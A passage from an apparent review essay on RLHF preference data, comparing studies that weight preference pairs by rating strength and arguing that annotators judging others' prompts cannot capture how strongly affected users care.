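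| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* | Reward models trained on choices | Reducing noise |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Language models' scores or judgements | Mainly weighting prompts |
| Whitfill and Slocum, first experiment | One person's prices for three improvements | Weighting prompts |
| Whitfill and Slocum, second experiment | A reward model's exact scores | Weighting prompts |
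| Whitfill and Slocum, third experiment | One annotator's price for each pair | Weighting prompts, perhaps with less noise |

In most of the human data, the first two purposes are hard to separate. A pair labelled "much better" is probably more important than one labelled "slightly better", and the annotator is also more likely to be right about it. A loss that gives the "much better" pair more weight could help for either reason. A developer could test this by comparing weights based on strength with weights based on how often annotators repeat their choices. If both worked equally well, asking the same question twice would be enough, and intensity ratings would not be needed.

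None of these studies tests whether intensity should let some people outweigh others. Whitfill and Slocum aim to satisfy a single developer. They combine five people's prices in their third experiment, but their rescaling removes any overall difference in how much those people care. The coffee study comes closer to distortion theory, but it did not use ratings in training.

Using HelpSteer2's unfiltered labels would be a start, since strong opposing preferences occur in 15% of its examples. But its annotators were judging answers to other people's prompts. An annotator who calls a response "much better" is giving an opinion about its quality and isn't affected by which response the user gets. Carla's preference is strong because of her own kidneys. Five healthy annotators might not know how much the warning matters, and they could agree with each other perfectly. Testing the aggregation in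 distortion theory would require feedback from people with different needs, about answers they would actually use.
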